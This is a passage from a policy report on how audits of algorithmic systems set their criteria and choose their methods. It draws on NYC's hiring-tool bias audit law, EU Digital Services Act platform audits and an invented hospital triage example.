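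Lam and colleagues take a different approach, allowing inferred characteristics in test data if the auditee justifies its inference method and calculates how likely errors would affect the impact ratio. They allow this because city officials indicated to them that auditors might use such data.

Leaving out applicants whose sex or race is unknown can be just as misleading. Suppose the résumé program selects 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, for a ratio of 0.90. It also selects 40 of 100 applicants who did not state their sex. If half of those 100 were women and all 40 of those selected were men, the true rates would be 56% for men and 36% for women, and the ratio would be 0.64. The city requires the audit to state how many people were left out, but not to calculate how much they could change the results. Gerchick and colleagues calculated this for the published audits and found that the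 tools could often violate the four-fifths rule once the missing data were taken into account.

The four-fifths rule also returned as an unofficial threshold. Nine interviewees described it as a flawed target they had to address to satisfy clients. In the earlier study of 13 reports that Gerchick and colleagues cite, 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may treat groups that equally, but employers with bad results also have a reason to decide that the law does not cover them. The choice of data could also affect the ratios. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

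The interviews are good evidence that these practices occurred. But the researchers invited 42 people and interviewed 17, all within about six months of the start of enforcement, so we can't tell from the interviews how common any of the practices became.

### Other auditors' criteria

ForHumanity, which writes criteria for AI audits, also published a document on bias audits under the law in 2021. Shea Brown of BABL AI helped write both that document and the 14 criteria, so any agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no author in common. Lam and colleagues reported in 2024 that industry had not yet widely adopted any of the criteria from independent bodies. One firm told Groves and colleagues that it followed ISAE 3000 and draft criteria from another organisation in the study.

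Some published reports contain little more than the table of ratios that the city requires, while others also assess how the company oversees its tool. Companies can call either kind a Local Law 144 bias audit. BABL AI has published reports on a matching model from the recruitment company Eightfold and a "fit score" from RippleMatch.

### What officials found about enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit finding the department's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

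The department reviewed the bias audits that 32 companies had posted and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Some of the 17 might turn out to be harmless, but the difference is too large to be explained by borderline cases. Written criteria can make reviewers consistent only if they use them, and the department had not used its formal workbook for such reviews. It also had not consulted the city's technology office.

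The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt also report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It promised written procedures, staff training and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

The department showed signs of a firmer approach in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's briefing, says the department has more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, and predicts more aggressive enforcement in general. In a speech that autumn, Levine emphasised using existing laws to regulate AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). Neither is evidence that the department has started to penalise employers for poor bias audits.

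The City Council is also considering new AI bills, one of which would require third-party validation before companies could sell or deploy AI systems. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, opposes that requirement on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber also objects that several of the bills require compliance with standards that nobody has written yet. The Chamber has an interest in weaker rules, but auditors who have had to work out what a "statistically significant bias audit" is may agree with this objection.

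### Good tailoring or overreach?

An employer could fairly object to the longer list of criteria. The law requires employers to obtain and publish certain figures, so an auditor who fails one for having no accountable committee or individual is enforcing a rule the council never passed. The extra work costs money, and Lam and colleagues acknowledge that their firm has a business interest in the wide adoption of audits. Results also become harder to compare if each auditor adds different criteria. A small company with an impact ratio of 0.98 might fail because it has no risk assessment, while a large one with a ratio of 0.6 might pass because its paperwork is excellent.

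The case for adding criteria is that the legal minimum can produce a number nobody can interpret. A ratio of 0.95 means little if the reader doesn't know which applicants it covers, what counted as selection or what the passing score was. Lam and colleagues also point out that companies can shop around for a lenient auditor, so an auditor that adds demanding criteria risks losing clients. This risk makes it less likely that auditors add criteria only to sell more work.

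Some of the additions are easier to defend than others. Criteria on the data, the outcome, the settings and the uncertainty help a reader understand the figure that the law requires, and an auditor would have trouble vouching for the figure without them. The risk assessment is justified when it can change the metric, as in the example on the first page. Governance is further from the law's subject, because a committee may well help the company reduce bias in the future but does not make the reported ratio more accurate.

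An auditor who adds criteria beyond those in the law should also explain why they left others out. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity but omits age and disability, which are also grounds for discrimination claims. If the résumé program marks people down for career gaps caused by illness, testing how it treats disabled applicants might protect them better than three criteria about who is accountable. Lam and colleagues would expect the risk assessment to identify such a bias, but they do not require an impact ratio for it.

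The auditor can answer most of the objection by reporting two conclusions. The first is whether the audit contains everything Local Law 144 requires. The second is whether the company met the auditor's own criteria, each listed with the reason for it. The small company with no risk assessment could then show the city that it had complied, and an applicant could still learn that nobody there had considered how the program might go wrong.

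## Who sets the criteria, and when they may change

New York City left auditors to work out what its law on hiring tools meant in practice, and firms such as BABL AI wrote their own criteria. Other people could have done it instead. There are four main candidates, and each has supporters:

- The auditee knows its own system and has to comply with the law all year, not only during the audit. The European Commission's rules for audits of large online platforms start from the auditee's own benchmarks.
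- The auditor is more independent. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define the metrics and the conditions for success themselves instead of checking an approach that the company has already chosen.
- A public or standards body could write one set of criteria for everybody. The audit firm Mazars (2023) asked the Commission for this, and Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, propose a permanent board for AI.
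- People affected by the system could help to decide. Jaursch and colleagues wanted the Commission at least to encourage auditors to consult users, affected groups, civil society organisations and independent experts.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a useful test of these answers because several audit firms assess many companies against the same legal text every year. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an annual independent audit, and 19 services published the first reports at the end of 2024. In August 2026, the Commission also designated a chatbot, ChatGPT, as a very large search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT has until the end of December to meet the additional obligations, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Its first audit report should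 be due around the end of 2027, because the audited period starts four months after designation and the auditor has a year from then.

### What the EU's rules say about criteria

The European Commission's 2024 regulation on these audits defines audit criteria as the criteria against which the auditor assesses compliance with each obligation. The platform and the auditor both help set them. Before any testing, the platform must describe its internal controls, including the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor then designs the methods without influence from the platform, but must define the criteria "on the basis of" the information that contains those benchmarks. The auditor also sets a materiality threshold, the point at which errors or deviations are serious enough to affect the conclusion.

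For example, the DSA requires platforms to handle users' complaints about moderation decisions in a "timely" manner, and Facebook's benchmark for this is 72 hours. If the auditor allowed up to 5% of cases to miss that benchmark, Facebook would comply if it handled 96% of complaints in time and fail if it handled 94%. But Facebook chose the benchmark itself, so it could have passed the same audit with a far slower service by choosing 30 days.

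The auditor can object to a lax benchmark, though perhaps not very forcefully. For each obligation, the Commission allows a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the auditor finds that a platform complies by the platform's own benchmarks but has remarks about them, the conclusion is "positive with comments". Deloitte, which audits platforms under the DSA, wrote that the final rules had removed any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own criteria for management's, a change that many audit firms and platforms had requested. It added that a platform and its chosen auditor could explore what kind of remark the auditor would make, and when. That comes uncomfortably close to influencing the auditor's conclusions, which the Commission forbids platforms to do.

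Other parts of the regulation give auditors a larger role. The Commission expects the choice of methods to depend on whether an obligation needs "contextual interpretations by the auditing organisation". For the protection of children, it wants auditors to understand which measures are appropriate and proportionate on the particular service, which they can hardly do if they leave all interpretation to the platform.

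### The first audits of Facebook and X

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, examined most of the reports and used EY's audit of Facebook as a main example. Under "audit criteria", EY repeated the text of the law and added definitions from Meta, Facebook's owner, where Meta had any. EY had agreed with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation, and its report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms.

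The 72 hours for "timely" is one of those definitions. Another concerns the duty to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Meta sets the threshold at seven violations in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block. Holznagel considers this surprisingly friendly to offenders. Meta had not defined "without undue delay" at all for reports from trusted flaggers, organisations whose reports platforms must prioritise. Holznagel found no place where EY interpreted the law or explained why any of Meta's definitions was inadequate.

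This approach may have led EY to miss a problem. The DSA requires large platforms to offer recommendations that are not based on profiling the user. Campaign groups had pointed out that this choice was "non-sticky" on Facebook and Instagram, meaning it did not last. EY did not raise the issue, and Holznagel thinks this is because EY had not considered whether the law requires an effective choice. That is plausible, but the report doesn't rule out that EY considered the question and thought the setting was good enough.

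The DSA requires terms and conditions in clear, plain and unambiguous language. X's auditor, FTI Consulting, applied specific readability tests to X's terms and disclosed its benchmark, so another auditor could repeat the tests and X could dispute the benchmark. But the tests measure only part of what the law requires. Readability formulas typically measure the length of words and sentences, so "We may remove any post we do not like" would score well without telling users what they are allowed to post. Holznagel also had to infer many of FTI's criteria, because FTI rarely stated them explicitly.

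### Must an auditor interpret the law?

Holznagel argues that auditors have no choice. The argument has five steps:

1. The DSA requires the auditor to assess whether the platform complies with the DSA.
2. Many of its obligations contain words such as "timely" and "frequently", and nobody can assess compliance without deciding what those words require.
3. An auditor who adopts the platform's definition without judging it is assessing compliance with the platform's reading of the law.
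4. The Commission's regulation cannot permit this, because the duty in the DSA itself takes priority. When the regulation tells auditors to use the platform's benchmarks, it can only mean that they should use compatible metrics.
5. Auditors therefore have to explain what each obligation requires and report when a platform's definition falls short.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth is weaker, because the Commission describes an auditor who finds a platform compliant "according to the benchmarks reported by the audited provider", which seems to mean more than using the same units. But criteria based on a benchmark do not have to be identical to it. If Meta had defined "frequently" as 500 violations a year, an auditor would surely have to give a negative conclusion, not a positive one with a comment. An auditor who would reject 500 is already interpreting the law, and the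 remaining disagreement is about whether to accept seven.

Before the Commission finished its rules, industry groups had objected to auditors defining the criteria. CCIA Europe (2023), a trade association for technology companies, argued that the Commission could not ask auditors to do this because professional standards allow them to assess compliance but not to give legal advice. Mazars also thought that auditors should not be responsible for criteria or materiality thresholds, mainly because results would otherwise be inconsistent. It wanted the Commission or an independent body to set common criteria as soon as practical, and auditors to use each platform's own criteria until then.

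An auditor's reading of the DSA binds nobody, since the Commission and the courts decide what it means. It is still fair to worry about auditors making law, because nobody elected them and a platform can't plan if five firms read "timely" in five ways. But the first audits followed ISAE 3000, as Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Checkbox*, and that standard requires auditors to determine that their criteria are suitable. They can't determine whether 72 hours is a suitable criterion without some view of what "timely" means. Holznagel accepts that more interpretation would produce more disagreement between auditors, but thinks this is useful because several reasoned answers could help the Commission and others reach a shared one.

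Comparability is a good reason to want common criteria, but not to rely on platforms' definitions in the meantime. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compares how platforms defined the same phrases in the first round. One phrase was "directly and easily accessible", which describes the option users must have to change how a platform selects content for them. The last column applies the definitions to an invented setting that every user can reach, but only after five taps.

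| Platform | Its definition of "directly and easily accessible" | The setting five taps away |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | "Intuitive, reliable, and easy-to-find entry-points" | Arguable |
| Pinterest | First shown as a pop-up, and reachable with one click | Fails |
| Snapchat | Available to "all users" | Passes |

EY audited all three. The same firm could therefore pass a design on one platform and fail it on another, so Mazars's temporary solution doesn't make even one auditor's results comparable across audits. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, contrasts this with financial auditing, whose standards and methods developed over decades.

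A platform's definition is even less reliable when the platform also supplies the evidence. Solarova and colleagues cite research that found TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only whether TikTok offers an explanation in plain language would have passed TikTok.

### A standards board

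Manheim and colleagues argue that AI companies should not set the standards for their own audits, just as nobody would accept a business that set its own accounting standards. They see a different weakness in government regulation, which tends to be static. In less than a year, ChatGPT's underlying model changed and the product gained the ability to handle images, so a standard written for the original version soon became inadequate.

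Manheim and colleagues propose an AI Audit Standards Board that would issue guidance continually, as accounting boards do when a new kind of transaction appears. It would rely on general principles, such as openness about how a company trains its models, and add specific rules that it could revise. Developers, auditors, regulators and the public would all take part. Manheim and colleagues leave the board's funding and structure to these groups, though those choices could determine whether the industry controls it. They acknowledge that a board would not solve this problem by itself.

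Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for audits of the most capable AI, with the added power to inspect auditors' work and withdraw their credentials. They would keep the goals of an audit stable and let the methods change. They warn that auditors working to overly rigid standards will check for formal compliance and miss the real risks, while overly loose standards let companies look for an auditor who will give them a favourable opinion.

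Solarova and colleagues also warn that too much standardisation would prevent audits from adapting to different platforms. A 72-hour limit for handling complaints may be reasonable when a platform has removed a holiday photograph, but it is far too long when a candidate's post is deleted the day before an election.

### People affected by the system

The Commission adopted only part of what Jaursch and colleagues had asked for. Auditors must examine whether and how the platform tested its assumptions about risk with the groups most affected, but they do not have to consult those groups themselves. If a platform interviewed a few teenagers about its child-protection measures, for example, the auditor could meet this requirement by checking the interview records.

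Auditors who don't consult outsiders can miss things that outsiders already know, such as the campaign groups' complaint about Facebook's feed setting. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, which compares audits of influencer marketing, also calls for benchmarks based on how that business works in practice. Affected people are well placed to judge how much harm a delay does. A shopkeeper who loses her account on a Friday can explain how 72 hours without it affects her weekend sales, though she is less likely to know how many complaints the auditor should sample.

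Affected people also disagree with one another. Pornhub has refused to introduce site-wide age verification partly because of the privacy risks for adult users, while EU officials want it in order to protect children. Consulting both groups would help an auditor understand the conflict, but someone with public authority has to decide how much privacy adults should give up. Manheim and colleagues want both the people who benefit from a system and the people it harms to take part, and to keep taking part as the system changes.

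### What changed in the later rounds

In the first round, FTI was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks (risks to society such as the spread of illegal content). X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's own investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. For the second round, in November 2025, X replaced FTI with BDO, as Albert (2025) describes in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, to withhold conclusions on obligations the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may hold evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. BDO withheld such conclusions for X.

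Albert thinks X chose an auditor it could expect to withhold conclusions. The evidence is circumstantial, because the DSA does not require platforms to keep the same auditor and changing auditors can protect independence. Still, the episode shows that when auditors set the criteria, a company that pays for its audit can avoid a strict interpretation by hiring a different auditor. By December 2025 the Commission had not formally said whether auditors may withhold conclusions in this way.

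KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds.

| Conclusions on individual obligations | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG, one of the auditors, describes this as a steady improvement. The figures are weak evidence of that, though platforms may well have improved. Each column adds up to 100%, so KPMG seems to have left out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion, including many under investigation. The second round also covered more services, and X had a new auditor, BDO, which gave it no negative conclusions on individual obligations but a negative opinion overall because of the number of investigations. EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram for the same reason. KPMG attributes the many comments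 on systemic risk duties to the broad and subjective interpretation of those duties, and sees a need for more guidance.

The clearest change came in protecting children online, where the Commission did provide guidance. It published guidelines in July 2025. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), most companies compare their own measures with these guidelines in their 2026 reports, which most had not done a year earlier. Snapchat, for example, added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks. FTI, now Pornhub's auditor, rejected the company's reasons for refusing age verification and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

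This suggests that a public body can replace dozens of private definitions fairly quickly, at least as the starting point. It doesn't show that children are safer, since a company can compare its measures with the guidelines and still protect children badly. The Commission also hasn't issued equally detailed guidance on every vague term. It has not amended the audit rules since publishing them in February 2024. However, on 4 December 2026 it opened a six-week call for evidence on how well the DSA is working, as Scott (2026) reports in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*.

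For a word like "timely", the best arrangement would probably combine all four answers. The Commission would set a default after hearing from users and platforms. A platform could depart from the default by giving reasons, which the auditor would have to accept or reject in the report. Where no default exists, the auditor should use the platform's definition only after explaining why it is a fair reading of the law.

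### Why auditors should fix the criteria before they see results

An auditor who chooses the criteria after seeing the results can get almost any conclusion. Suppose the résumé program from earlier sections is unfair, and any one sound test would detect this 80% of the time. An auditor who runs a single test has a 20% chance of wrongly passing the program. If the auditor runs five independent tests and reports whichever gives the best result, the chance of at least one pass is

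1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

The program now passes two-thirds of the time, even though every test was sound. Tests that share the same data usually agree more often than in this example, so the real effect would be smaller but in the same direction.

Scientists deal with this problem through pre-registration, recording their questions, metrics and conditions for success before they know the results. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration for audits too. It also benefits the auditee, because the auditor can't raise the threshold after seeing a result that would have passed.

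### Why auditors need to be able to widen the scope

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to adjust the scope during the audit, because important problems may appear only then. Otherwise, a company can agree to a narrow audit, pass it, and leave its worst risks unexamined.

In the invented hospital whose software sorts patients' messages by urgency, the auditor plans to test how well the software ranks written messages. While collecting them, the auditor notices that messages with a photograph attached never reach the nurses' queue. Nobody had thought of this when drawing up the criteria. An auditor who ignored the problem because it was not in the plan would fail a patient who had sent a picture of an infected wound.

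Pre-registration prevents an auditor from hiding or reshaping a planned result. It does not have to prevent the auditor from looking at anything else.

### A dated plan and a public log of changes

The EU's rules already partly combine advance planning with room to change methods. The European Commission requires the audit report to describe the criteria, materiality thresholds and tests that the auditor designed before starting, along with any changes of method. If auditors have reasonable doubts about what a platform has told them, they must adapt their methods to get the evidence they need.

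But readers first see the plan in the finished report, so they have only the auditor's word that it was written before testing. KPMG also found that reports disclosed their methods inconsistently and that some did not specify the approach for each obligation. A better rule would require the auditor to deposit a dated copy of the plan with a regulator or another outside body before testing, log each change on the day it is made, and publish the plan and log with the report. At the hospital, such a log might look like this.

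| Date | Change | What the auditor had seen | What the report says |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | None; the auditor deposits the plan, under which the assistant must mark at least 98% of urgent messages urgent. | No results | The plan, in full |
| 20 March | The auditor adds messages with photographs. | Three such messages that never reached the queue | A separate, unplanned finding, which the auditor checked on April's messages |
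| 27 March | The hospital asks for a threshold of 92%, because clinicians often disagree about urgency. | A result of 93.1% | The hospital failed at 98%; its objection appears beside the result |

The auditor can add a test at any time but cannot drop a planned one or relax its threshold without reporting the original result. If one set of data raises a suspicion, the auditor should test it on another set if possible, because the pattern in the first may be due to chance. The log should also record who asked for each change.

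The hospital may be right that 98% was unrealistic. If two careful clinicians agree on only 95% of messages, hardly any system could reach 98%. The auditor should then explain this and choose a different threshold for the next audit. Changing the threshold for this audit would turn a failure into a pass after everybody had seen the result.

Criteria can also change when the law or official guidance changes. According to Google, EY finished its second audit of YouTube on 27 August 2025. The audit period had ended in May, and the Commission published its guidelines on children in July. It would be unfair to fail a company for not following guidelines that did not yet exist, but these guidelines explain a duty that was already in the DSA, so they are relevant to what the company should have been doing. An auditor could base the conclusion on the criteria in the plan and report separately how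 the service compares with the new guidance.

The report should also record faults that the company repairs during the audit. Manheim and colleagues argue that auditors should report a safety failure even if the company fixes it before release, because one fault suggests there may be others. The EU's rules also require the report to record a period of non-compliance that has since ended. KPMG found that some auditors used the label "positive with comments but remediated during audit period". Readers could take that label to mean that the platform had complied throughout, so the auditor should add when the fault began and when the platform corrected it.

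### When the auditee knows the criteria

A plan published in advance shows the auditee what it has to achieve, which is often harmless or even helpful. If the hospital puts the emergency number on its website because the audit will check for it, patients benefit just as much as if the hospital had done so unprompted.

Problems start when a criterion stands in for something harder to measure. Facebook could meet its 72-hour benchmark by sending every complainant a standard refusal within an hour. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that people who have to meet a target tend to pursue the number and neglect its purpose. An auditor can make this harder by pairing measures, such as counting how many complaints Facebook answered in time and having independent reviewers decide a random sample again.

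The auditor can tell the auditee the criterion without revealing the test. The hospital should know that the assistant must mark 98% of urgent messages as urgent, but not which 1,000 messages the auditor will use. If the hospital knew, its supplier could tune the assistant to those messages without improving how it handles others. The EU's rules likewise forbid platforms from interfering in the choice of samples.

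Keeping a test secret matters even if nobody trains a model on it. Manheim and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI for testing AI systems. OpenAI had undisclosed access to the problems and many of the answers. A developer with such access could try several versions of a model and release the one that happened to score best, which would make the score misleading.

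Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. They also suggest that auditors add canary data, distinctive pieces of text planted in the test. If a later model can reproduce one, its developer probably trained it on the test. The auditor should also confirm that the system being tested is the one people use, because a company that knows the criteria could submit a more careful version for the audit. At the hospital, the auditor could do this by taking the assistant's labels from the live queue instead of asking the supplier to run the messages again.

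## Combining tests, interviews and reviews of daily operation

Most audits need several kinds of evidence because each kind misses something. For example, the assistant's labels from the live queue show the hospital's auditor how the software sorted the messages, but not whether a nurse read them in time. The table compares six families of methods at the hospital.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish | Access the auditor needs |
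|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative tests | How often the assistant marks urgent messages urgent | Whether a nurse acts on the label | The system's output, and messages that clinicians have judged |
| Inspection of documents and code | What the hospital decided, and how the supplier meant the assistant to work | Whether staff follow the policy | Policies, contracts, settings and source code |
| Staff interviews | How people understand their work, and habits that nobody wrote down | How often something happens | Private time with nurses and engineers as well as managers |
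| Interviews with users and affected people | What harm a delay does, and problems the hospital never recorded | What went wrong inside the software | A way to reach patients, including those who gave up |
| Observation of work | What nurses do with the labels on an ordinary shift | Rare events | Permission to sit with the nurses, with safeguards for patients' privacy |
| Logs and incident records | What happened over months of use, and when | Anything the software doesn't record | The raw records, and someone who can explain each field |

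A test is informative only if it resembles real use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this external validity. A system will probably do better on 500 sample messages that an auditor wrote in complete sentences than on messages from patients who type "cant breathe since tues".

Auditors can use documents to check what people say in interviews. Albert reports that X told its first auditor it had separately assessed data-related risks but failed to produce the assessment. Documents are weaker evidence of what a company does. According to Albert, most auditors in the first round of DSA audits largely limited their work on systemic risks to procedural checks, such as whether a platform had linked each risk it identified to a remedy. A platform can pass that check even if the remedy doesn't work.

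Auditors can get more from interviews by planning the questions and choosing whom to ask. *Impact Matters!* (2026) describes an audit method with at least four interviews covering 218 questions in total. Separate interviews on the project's governance and on the AI system let the auditor question the people who know each subject. The method includes users or affected people only where necessary and relevant, which risks leaving out the people most likely to know about a failure. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that users and outside researchers often see behaviour that controlled tests miss.

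People may also work differently when an auditor is watching. At the hospital, the auditor can check this by comparing the log for the observed shift with logs from the previous month.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* combines interviews about how an organisation built and runs a system with an analysis of its data, models and results, because the two give "complementary but incomplete signals". The researchers tried this combination on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each system. They did not compare it with tests alone or interviews alone, so the trial does not show how much combining them adds.

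### What kind of access to ask for

Not everyone uses auditors' terms for access to an AI system in the same way. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and observe outputs, while one with white-box access can also examine the model's internal numbers, such as its weights. Owotogbe and colleagues use "outside-the-box" for access to material such as code, documentation, data and the developer's test results.

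"Grey-box" is the most confusing term because sources define it differently. Brundage and colleagues use it for a level of access to the model between black-box and white-box, and they class logs separately as outside-the-box material. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access includes the logs, the standing instructions given to the model and records of the tools it used, but not the model's weights. An access agreement should therefore name the records the auditor will receive.

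More access is not always more useful. The hospital's auditor needs the original messages, the labels and the times at which nurses opened each message. None of the hospital's criteria requires the auditor to see the assistant's weights, though they might help its supplier explain a failure. For the most capable models, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, but that a significant jump in capability might require grey-box access and substantial information.

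Privacy measures can make a test unreliable even when the auditee cooperates. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. The simulated auditor had the simple task of comparing results between groups, using either summary statistics or individual records with or without the model's outputs. Removing or anonymising parts of the individual records could greatly increase the auditor's errors. If the hospital gave its auditor only a tenth of three months' messages, the sample would contain about 100 of the roughly 1,000 urgent messages, and perhaps only a handful of those would be in Spanish. Letting the auditor analyse the full records on the hospital's own computers may be a better way to protect patients.

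### Running the tests or checking someone else's

An auditor with good access still has to choose between direct assessment and indirect verification. Solarova and colleagues list the five techniques that ISAE 3000 offers for gathering evidence:

- inspecting records, settings or samples of code;
- observing a process while someone else carries it out;
- asking knowledgeable people;
- getting confirmation from a third party;
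- carrying out a procedure again independently.

In Lam and colleagues' indirect procedure, the auditor can verify a figure by watching the auditee repeat the calculation. This catches false figures and arithmetic mistakes, but it may not reveal that the auditee tested the wrong thing. The hospital's supplier could repeat its calculation in front of the auditor and get 98% every time, because it tests the assistant on complete messages. The auditor would find the website's 1,000-character limit only by asking where the test messages came from or by testing messages as patients typed them.

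Direct assessment would probably expose the limit sooner, but it takes more time and the auditor can make mistakes too. Lam and colleagues allow auditors to mix methods. The hospital's auditor could test the label on urgent messages directly, because a failure there could kill someone, and ask a colleague who did not design the test to review it. For the website notice, checking the hospital's own records and a few live pages would be enough.

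### Four platforms, three duties and many kinds of test

Auditors may use different methods to assess the same duty. Solarova and colleagues compared the first DSA audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. EY audited the first three platforms and KPMG audited TikTok.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the setting | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Could not establish that the setting worked throughout the period |
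| Don't show minors advertisements based on profiling | Reported that YouTube identifies minors with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure or method | Accepted the age that users state; Meta shows no advertisements to users it identifies as minors | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, because the European Commission was investigating |
| Don't target advertisements using sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers could not select such data | Relied on a contract that assigned responsibility for the data | Tested whether the platform blocked advertisements with forbidden keywords |

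Only the YouTube auditors reported seeing a user's setting change the recommendations, and they did not report by how much. The keyword test on TikTok has a different weakness, because an advertiser could reach people with diabetes without using a forbidden word, by targeting viewers of videos about insulin pumps.

KPMG acknowledged that it could not get enough evidence about TikTok's settings for the whole period, and TikTok received a negative conclusion. The other platforms received positive conclusions, although their auditors faced similar difficulties. Readers who compare only the conclusions might think TikTok did worse, when the main difference may be that its auditor was more open about the limits of its work.

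The comparison covers four public reports, and confidential versions may describe better tests. But DSA Observatory found similar variation when it compared audits of eight platforms on their duty to let influencers label commercial posts. The auditors interpreted the duty differently and varied in rigour, yet found all eight platforms compliant.

In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok by running three pairs of simulated users for ten days. Each pair was a minor and an adult with the same interests. TikTok showed the accounts 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained some kind of advertising. The ads that companies had paid TikTok to show did not appear to be tailored to the minors' interests, which is consistent with the law.

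Other commercial posts were closely tailored to those interests, including some by influencers who had not disclosed that a brand was paying them. The researchers found this tailoring five to eight times stronger than in the formal advertisements shown to adults. The law counts only content that someone pays the platform to promote as advertising, so the ban does not cover these posts. An auditor who tested only formal advertisements would correctly conclude that TikTok complied with the ban, but would miss most of the problem.

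The test used only three pairs of accounts, too few to represent TikTok's users, and relied on an AI model to classify the videos. In their comparison of the audit reports, Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users do not behave much like real ones and that other researchers have had trouble replicating such audits. They recommend adding these tests to ordinary audits, which also cover matters that simulated users cannot examine, such as security and governance.

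### Matching the method to the criterion

A useful rule is to identify what event would violate the criterion and choose the method that can detect that event most directly. The auditor should then add a second method that is unlikely to fail for the same reason. The table applies this rule to four of the hospital's criteria.

| Criterion | What would make it false | Main method | Second method |
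|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant marks at least 98% of urgent messages urgent. | Too many urgent messages with another label | Have clinicians judge a random sample of messages | Search incident records for patients whom a wrong label delayed |
| A nurse opens every routine message within a working day. | A message that stays unopened for longer | Check the queue's log | Watch a shift to see whether nurses read what they open |
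| The website explains the sorting before a patient can send a message. | A route to sending that skips the notice | Try the website on phones and computers | Ask patients what they saw |
| The translation company deletes every message within 24 hours. | A message that is still there the next day | Send marked test messages and search the company's storage and backups a day later | Inspect the deletion settings |

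The translation company's contract is missing from the last row because the contract shows only what the company promised. If the company refuses access to its storage, the auditor can conclude that the contract requires the company to delete the messages, but not that the company does so.

### How auditors choose their tools

Auditors often can't buy a tool for the method they have chosen. Ojewale and colleagues found more than a hundred tools for measuring a system's performance but only two specifically for qualitative analysis, such as interpreting interviews. The auditors they interviewed often adapted existing tools or built their own. One journalist said the custom programs they wrote to collect data from websites kept breaking.

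A popular tool may also be the wrong one. The most popular performance tool that Ojewale and colleagues found on the code-sharing site GitHub was SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. Applied to the résumé program, it might show that years of experience had the largest effect on an applicant's score, but not whether that effect was fair to someone who had taken time off to care for a child. Ojewale and colleagues cite earlier research warning that people easily misuse such results, and one auditor at a start-up doubted that some common methods were valid.

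Preparing the data can take longer than testing it. A government auditor estimated that "90% of the work" was figuring out what the tables and columns meant and whether it made sense to combine them. The researchers found no tool designed for this, but they stopped adding tools in September 2023, so more may be available now. They also recruited interviewees partly through their own contacts in North America and Europe.

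Some auditors prefer to collect their own data even when a company offers to supply it. A company may ask researchers to disclose their plans before granting access, which gives it time to prepare. One journalist warned that "inside access can actually be a trap" because the company controls what the auditor sees, whereas the system's outputs affect people directly. An auditor can use both sources, for example by comparing the company's records with independently collected outputs.

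### Using interviews to design tests, and tests to plan interviews

Early interviews can change what an auditor measures. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) spent two years working with Uber drivers in the UK and an organisation that represents gig workers. One of the drivers' concerns was how working time is defined. Uber counted only the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger, while an employment tribunal had also counted time spent waiting for a job. A driver who earns £120 in ten hours, six of them on jobs, makes £20 an hour by Uber's definition and £12 by the tribunal's.

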